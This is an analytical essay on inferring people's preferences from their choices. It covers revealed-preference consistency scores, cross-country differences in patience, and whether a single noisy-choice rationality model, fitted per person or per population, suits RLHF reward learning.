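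In the first week a shopper paid €18 for bundle A when bundle B cost €12. If she was choosing what she wanted, she must have preferred A. In the second week she paid €18 for B when A cost €12, so she must have preferred B. No fixed set of wants can explain both purchases. Buying B in the first week and A in the second would have been consistent, because each time the other bundle cost more than she would have spent.

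Economists call this a test of revealed preference. They also score how serious the contradictions are by how far a person's budgets would have to shrink to remove them. If we counted only two thirds of what the shopper spent each week, or €12, the other bundle would no longer be cheaper and the contradiction would disappear. Her score is therefore 0.67, while a perfectly consistent person scores 1.

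A high score does not prove good judgement, because the test requires only that people rank the options in a stable order, however strange. Someone with a bias that works the same way every time can get a perfect score. Shoppers in real shops can also score low without judging badly, for example if they had guests in the second week who loved pears.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) avoided most such changes by running the test as an experiment. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that a random draw would decide which account paid. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round, as the prices of apples and pears did in the example.

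People with higher incomes or more education were more consistent, as were younger people. The 2011 version of the study reported that men were more consistent than women. When the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency, the household had on average 15% to 19% more wealth than households of similar income, education and structure. Choi and colleagues infer that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions. This is plausible, but wealth might also give people more practice with financial choices.

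The study covers only one rich country, the Netherlands, so it cannot show whether Dutch people are more consistent than others. L'Haridon and Vieider's data allow an indirect comparison with poorer countries. Their model estimates how widely a student's answers scatter around the values it predicts. This scatter was generally larger in poorer countries. For a gamble that pays either €20 or nothing, its standard deviation was about €3 in the United States and €5 in Cambodia.

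Some of the scatter probably reflects mistakes, because it was smaller among students with better grades and larger among humanities and social science students than among economics students. But the estimate also includes any failure of the model to describe what people want. If a model developed mainly with Western participants fits Cambodians less well, Cambodians will look more prone to error even if they choose just as carefully.

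### Wants, circumstances and mistakes

The same problem affects measures of patience. Suppose someone takes $500 today rather than $550 in a year. She may care less about next year, but she may also live where prices rise by 50% a year, so that the $550 would buy only what $367 buys now. Or she may doubt that the money will come, since waiting pays more on average only if she is at least 91% sure of getting it. She may also have misjudged the offer.

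Ruggeri and colleagues' results suggest that circumstances strongly affect how people choose between money now and money later. People in countries with very high inflation preferred immediate gains much more strongly than people elsewhere, but were not similarly keen to delay payments. They were less likely to show most of the inconsistent patterns, including present bias, apparently because many of them took the money now whatever the offer.

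Differences in income can also be mistaken for differences in patience. When Americans received relief payments in 2020, people on lower incomes briefly spent more than 23 times their usual amount, compared with about ten times for people on middle and higher incomes. But those on higher incomes spent the most in dollars, and apart from the first few days, all three groups' spending followed almost the same pattern relative to their usual spending.

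Falk and colleagues tried to remove one of these influences, inflation, by telling people to assume there would be none. But someone who has seen her savings lose their value may still answer from experience instead of from the premise, as Luria's villagers did. The survey therefore can't show how much of the gap in patience between rich and poor countries comes from differences in what people want. Some of the gap may also come from mistakes, since people who rated themselves better at maths were more patient in almost every country.

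Experiments would be more informative if they varied the offer. If people refuse to wait because of inflation, promising a sum that rises with prices should change their answer. If they distrust the offer, a form of payment they already trust should make them more willing to wait. If they have misunderstood the offer, explaining it should change their minds. People who still take the money now under all these conditions probably do care less about next year.

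A consistency test cannot replace such experiments, because someone who always takes the money now will get a perfect score whether she does so because she expects prices to soar or because she does not care about next year.

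## Whether one model of human error can serve preference inference across populations

Developers train many AI systems on people's choices, so researchers have to infer people's preferences from those choices. They usually apply one simple model of rationality to everyone.

### The noisy-choice model

On the usual model, people tend to choose the option they value more but sometimes slip, and they slip more often when the options are close in value. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard formula. If *u*A and *u*B are the values a person places on options A and B, then:

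P(chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*b*(*u*A − *u*B)))

The number *b* measures consistency. Someone with a *b* of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a very high *b* almost always takes the option she values more.

Suppose Rosa and Tom both value A over B by 1 unit. Rosa is consistent (*b* = 2) and chooses A 88% of the time. Tom is less consistent (*b* = 0.5) and chooses it 62% of the time. An observer who assumes that *b* is 1 for both of them has to attribute the difference to their preferences. From the formula, she infers that Rosa values A over B by 2 units and Tom by only 0.5, so Tom's preference seems a quarter as strong as Rosa's even though they are equal.

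This mistake is harmless if the observer only wants to know which options Tom prefers. The wrong *b* scales all the estimated differences between his options by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But it can lead her to the wrong choice when she has to weigh Tom's preferences against Rosa's. Suppose Rosa values A over B by 1 unit, Tom values B over A by 1.5, and the observer must pick one option for both. B is better overall by half a unit, but the observer estimates Rosa's preference at 2 and Tom's at 0.75, so she picks A.

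Watching them for longer does not help, because the formula depends only on *b* multiplied by the difference in value. Rosa behaves exactly like someone with a *b* of 1 who values A 2 units more than B. To tell the two apart, the observer must learn from another source how much is at stake for each person.

This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Human annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard method treats all annotators as if their preferences worked the same way. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) fixes noise at the same level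 for everyone "for simplicity". This simplification is reasonable in a theoretical paper, but less so in a system that has to combine many people's preferences.

A single value of *b* may not describe even one person's choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports a model of choices between gambles with separate values of *b* for gains and losses. In one analysis, the best fit for human participants was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, which means they chose between losses almost at random. The model may also misdescribe what people want when they face losses, which would make their choices look noisy.

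### Errors in one direction

The noisy-choice model allows for random slips but not for biases, which can make a person choose B nearly every time even though she prefers A.

Suppose someone takes €100 now over €110 in a month. She may be steadily impatient, so that each month's delay multiplies the value of money by 0.9. Or she may be biased towards the present, so that she multiplies the value of any later payment by 0.9, however long the delay. In both cases the €110 is worth €99 to her today. An observer can tell these explanations apart by asking her to choose between €100 in 12 months and €110 in 13.

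| Explanation | €100 now | €110 in 1 month | €100 in 12 months | €110 in 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady impatience | €100 | €99 | €28.2 | €28.0 |
| Bias towards the present | €100 | €99 | €90 | €99 |
| Distrust: any later payment has a 90% chance of arriving | €100 | €99 | €90 | €99 |

*What each offer is worth to her today.*

A steadily impatient person takes the €100 again, while a person with present bias switches to the €110. These answers distinguish the two, but someone who distrusts all promises of later payment equally, as in the last row, gives the same answers as someone with present bias. Those two people need different kinds of help. A person with present bias may welcome a savings account that she can't touch for a year, but it would make things worse for the distrustful person.

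### Why more observation does not settle it

Further questions could separate present bias from distrust, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some rival explanations survive every question. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives the value she places on each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her errors. They then suppose that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Three explanations still fit perfectly:

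- She wants nothing at all and just happens to behave this way.
- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and gets every choice wrong.

These explanations sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that they can't be ruled out by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with absurd rivals. All three are about as simple as any explanation could be, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation also produces another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

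Yet people often agree in their everyday judgements about what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions serve the same purpose as the principle of charity.

The proof already applies to a single person. Differences between people do not strengthen it, but they make the remedy harder to apply, because the assumption that breaks the tie may suit one population and not another. Suppose an observer assumes that people's choices about next year show what they really want. This is a good way to detect present bias where prices are stable and banks are reliable. But if people have learned not to count on promised payments, the observer will mistake their sensible caution for weakness of will.

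Armstrong and Mindermann cite cultural differences as a reason to think that any division of behaviour into wants and errors depends partly on who makes it. They mention Nisbett's work and a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. Some of Nisbett's findings have failed to replicate, but the argument does not depend on them, since Allais and Savage, both Western academics, disagreed about whether the same choices were mistaken.

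In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. An observer who already knows what people want in some tasks can work out their errors there, then use what she has learned to infer what people want in other tasks. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge about people. The approach also assumes that errors carry over between tasks and, if the people differ too, that both groups make the same errors.

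### How much a wrong model costs

A shared model might be good enough if small errors in the rationality model produced only small errors about what people want. The early simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) were discouraging. They compared an observer who knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had with one who always used the noisy-choice model. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, an agent on a grid can see at most four steps ahead, so it heads for a poor reward nearby instead of a better one out of sight. An observer using the noisy-choice model concludes that the two rewards are about equally good.

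An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who has no real chance to judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys one in flashy packaging instead. A robot that overlooks this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the observer mistakes the best available choice for the worst and moves towards the opposite of what the person wants. The options people know about or can afford differ between populations, so this mistake is easy to make when a model built in one place is applied in another.

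Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that even a tiny error in the model can, in the worst case, lead an observer to get a person's wants badly wrong. They could construct such a person however closely they required the person to match the model. But this imaginary person departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to record, which real people are unlikely to do.

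They also proved that the squared error in the inferred wants is, on average, at most a fixed multiple of the difference between how people behave and how the model predicts they will. The bound requires people's choices to respond smoothly to their wants. Roughly, as a want grows stronger, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again.

For short-sightedness, the limit on the difference in behaviour is proportional to

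|*g*₁ − *g*₂| ÷ ((1 − *g*₁)(1 − *g*₂))

where *g*₁ is the factor by which the observer thinks people discount each further step into the future, and *g*₂ is the true factor. If she assumes 0.9 and the truth is 0.8, this comes to 5. If she assumes 0.99 and the truth is 0.98, it comes to 50, although her error is only a tenth as large. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for people who look far ahead.

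Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated players and with ten real people, who tried to land a spacecraft in a video game. The people did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The more closely the observer's model matched how they played, the better it located the landing pad they were aiming for. But the researchers combined all ten people's play into one model, so the experiment can't show whether a model fitted to some players would misinterpret others.

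If populations differ only modestly in their errors, this result gives some support to using one model for all of them. But Hong and colleagues warn that when the smoothness condition fails, an observer relying on the guarantee could be catastrophically wrong without knowing it.

### One model for everyone

There is a good case for a single model. The main biases in choices about money, risk and time appear in nearly every country researchers have studied, and most of the variation is between people in the same country. A single model needs little data about any one person. It also gives two people who make the same choices the same interpretation, wherever they come from.

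But a single model of human error can be wrong about nearly everyone. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, had five language models predict how people choose between gambles, and compared the predictions with real answers to 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at .94 with choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only .48. More capable models tended to predict more rational choices. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

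Choosing the lower average payoff is not always an error, since people can avoid risk and still follow expected utility theory. The predictions were poor either way, and GPT-4o's had a correlation of about .61 with the real choices. These models date from 2024, but newer models may not be much more like people. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the best fit for GPT-5.1's own choices between gambles had a *b* of 1,000 for gains and 802 for losses, so its choices were almost perfectly consistent.

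In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave the language models 47 examples of a person choosing one set of objects over others and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's answers correlated at .97 with people's answers. Psychologists had already found that people interpret others' choices as if others were more rational than they are. Asking people to check an AI system's interpretation of someone else is therefore a weak safeguard against overestimating that person's rationality, because they will tend to agree with the system even when both are wrong.

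Using a single value of *b* for everyone also gives less weight to less consistent people, as it did to Tom. If richer and better educated annotators are more consistent, as such people were in the Dutch experiment, an observer who does this will in effect give more weight to those annotators' preferences.

### Fitting the model to each person

The second position keeps one formula for everyone but estimates its parameters separately for each person, so that Rosa gets a *b* of 2 and Tom a *b* of 0.5. But nobody answers enough questions to make these estimates reliable. An estimate from five choices is mostly noise, and averaging over everyone removes the differences between people.

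Statisticians deal with this by partial pooling, which means taking a weighted average of the two:

estimate = *w* × (person's own result) + (1 − *w*) × (average for everyone)

*w* = *T* ÷ (*T* + *V*)

*T* is the true variance between people, and *V* is the error variance of one person's own result. Suppose people multiply later payments by 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so *T* is 0.01. Ana's first five answers suggest a factor of 0.6, but with so few answers *V* is 0.03. Her own result therefore gets a weight of *T*/(*T* + *V*) = 0.25, and the estimate is about 0.83. If fifty answers also point to 0.6, *V* falls to 0.003 and the weight rises to 0.77, so the estimate moves further from the population average towards Ana's own result, to 0.67.

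Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, analysed ratings of chatbot answers from 1,394 participants in PRISM, a study in which people in 75 countries scored answers from 0 to 100. For each participant, Raj estimated how generous their scores were overall and how steeply those scores rose with the scores from a shared reward model.

| Method | Typical error in predicting a score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One fit for everyone | 25.5 points | |
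| A separate fit for each person | 23.7 points | 7.0% |
| Partial pooling | 23.3 points | 8.6% |

Partial pooling did best, by a modest margin. It began to beat the single fit once a person had given about five ratings, while separate fits needed about 20 to match the single fit. Most of the gain came from learning who gives high or low scores in general, which gives little information about errors of reasoning. Partial pooling did not improve predictions of which of two answers a person would prefer, because rescaling someone's scores leaves their order unchanged.

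Raj also checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English could replace the personal estimates. Only the relation between gender and overall generosity remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it accounted for just 1.8% of the variation. Knowing someone's region could not replace a handful of their own ratings. Region might matter more in a broader sample, because people who join an international study of chatbots may resemble one another more than their compatriots do.

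Giving each person their own parameters does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If someone's scores barely rise when the reward model's do, they may be avoiding extreme scores, or they may care less about whatever the reward model measures. Raj attributes most of this variation to differences in values.

Some methods assume from the start that people want the same things and differ only in how consistently they choose them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes such a model, in which annotators' consistency depends on facts about them and their situation. Consistency can even be negative, which means that someone tends to choose the worse answer. Suppose most annotators like short answers and a minority likes detailed ones. Since the model allows only one set of wants, the best fit may be that everyone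 likes short answers and the minority usually chooses wrongly. An observer who took this at face value would reverse the minority's choices, and so sharply violate the principle of charity. This reversal is the "flip" in the title of *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a paper on learning from several experts.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that takes the opposite approach. It learns a few basic sets of preferences from many annotators, then represents each person as a mixture of those sets. A few comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's mixture. People who love detailed answers now get their own mixture, but if they chose long answers only because length made a false answer look convincing, the method will record that error as something they want.

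Consistency can also vary from one judgement to the next. Horter and colleagues ask a language model how likely a cognitive bias is to have influenced a particular choice, and lower *b* for that choice if the probability is high. With one possible setting of their formula, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a *b* of 0.98 and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02, so the second hardly counts. An answer that makes the error in the Linda problem therefore gets very little weight compared with one that avoids it.

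The method worked well on the researchers' own test. Among language models trained on data that favoured the biased answer three times out of four, those that used the adjustment chose unbiased answers more often than those that did not. But the researchers generated these biased preferences themselves instead of collecting them from people, and nearly all the questions had an answer that counted as correct or least biased. Questions about what people want often have no such answer. How much a person's choices count then depends on what the language model treats as a bias, and a reader who took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist would lose influence for a sensible interpretation.

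*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes testing each annotator instead. Researchers would ask the same question at different times, in different words and with the options in a different order, then give more weight to people whose answers stay the same. This at least uses evidence about each person, but it deliberately reduces the influence of less consistent people, which the single model did by accident. Researchers could give Tom's wants their full weight by using their estimate of his *b* to correct for his slips instead of to decide how much he should count.

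### Different models for different populations

The third position is that some populations need different models. Fitting a parameter cannot correct a model that leaves out the real cause of a person's behaviour. If the model has a term for present bias but none for distrust, the observer will get a precise estimate of present bias for someone who acts out of distrust and has no present bias.

But an observer can always combine separate models into one larger model with terms for present bias, distrust and inflation, any of which can be zero. The second and third positions then differ mainly in whether the values of these terms depend on evidence about a person and her circumstances or on the group she belongs to.

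Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out a reward function from behaviour, to two cultural groups separately. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a cooking game in which they could give onions to a player with a worse kitchen, which left less time to make their own soup. In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. The researchers then trained a separate AI agent on each group's play, and the agent trained on Latino players was more generous.

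The difference between the groups was real in that round but small compared with the differences within them. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, larger than the averages, and going by the published statistics, group membership accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The groups also differed in more than ethnicity. For instance, 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers report that gender and political leaning influenced how people played. Participants shared roughly twice as much after a single round in which another player helped them.

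Training widened this modest difference. The Latino participants had shared 1.7 times as much as the White participants, but their agent valued the other player having an onion more than three times as highly. The values were 0.27 and 0.08, on a scale from 0 for an agent that never shares to 1 for an agent that always does. When the researchers applied these values to a new task in which the agents could donate money, the Latino agent again gave more. They did not check whether Latino people would also give more in that task. They note that Maasai men play a trust game differently when it is described in terms of a local tradition of gifts, so generosity in one setting may not carry over to another.

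The experiment does not test whether the two groups differ in error. The researchers used the same noisy-choice assumption for both, so any difference in skill, attention or understanding of the game would have appeared as a difference in altruism. For example, a player who did not notice the call for help would have looked selfish.

A system might also adjust to people according to the language they use. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reported that GPT gave more holistic and interdependent answers in Chinese, and more analytic and independent ones in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with eight language models and more questions, and found almost no overall effect of language, although a few models showed one on particular tasks.

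Sun and Wang's replication is an imperfect test of some of the original findings. They had to write new questions because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they also told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could have removed the difference they were looking for. Still, if the tendency disappears after such changes, developers can't rely on it to fit a system to its users.

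Other results are just as uneven. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports that models put more objects into a landscape when asked in Chinese (10.7 on average) than in English (8.9), but that using Chinese did not produce the expected way of relating concepts. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found more holistic descriptions of pictures in Japanese, though translation alone changed how holistic the descriptions were, and the content of the pictures mattered a great deal. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) reports that models focus more on causes in Chinese and on effects in English.

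*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how people and language models interpret words such as "this" and "that". Chinese and English speakers answered differently, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar answers in both languages, never more than six percentage points apart. So a user who writes in Chinese may get a model of human behaviour that is closer to how English speakers think, or one that exaggerates how Chinese speakers think.

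### The danger of stereotyping

When an observer knows only a person's group, the group's average is the best guess, and partial pooling can use it as a starting point. How much this helps depends on how much of the variation lies between groups. If it is 4%, as in the cooking game, knowing the group reduces the typical error by about 2%. For patience, where 13.5% of the variation was between countries, the reduction is about 7%. For loss aversion, where the share was about 30%, it is 16%. Observing a few of the person's own choices will often reduce the error more than knowing the group does.

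Partial pooling misrepresents people who are unlike their group. Raj found that it made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and it pulls estimates for people with few ratings most strongly towards the average. If members of a minority give fewer ratings, the method will erase more of what distinguishes them. Raj recommends checking how well the method works for such raters when a decision depends on unusual views. Pooling towards each group's own average would protect minorities as groups, but it would still misrepresent unusual members of a group.

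Stereotypes about people's errors do more harm than stereotypes about what they want. If an observer wrongly expects Ana to be generous because she is Latina, her own choices will soon correct the mistake. But suppose the observer believes that people in Ana's group are inconsistent and sets *b* at 0.5 instead of 2. Under the noisy-choice formula, each of Ana's choices then counts only a quarter as much as evidence of what she wants. Anything unexpected she does looks like another slip, so her behaviour does little to correct the observer's belief about her group.

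This favours the second position, with one formula that covers the main errors and parameters that start at the average for everyone and adjust quickly to the individual. Where populations clearly differ in their circumstances, an observer can measure those circumstances directly. For example, local inflation helps to explain why someone refuses to wait for money, whatever their culture. Group averages for errors deserve the most caution, because the evidence for them is often weak and a person has little chance to disprove them through her own choices.
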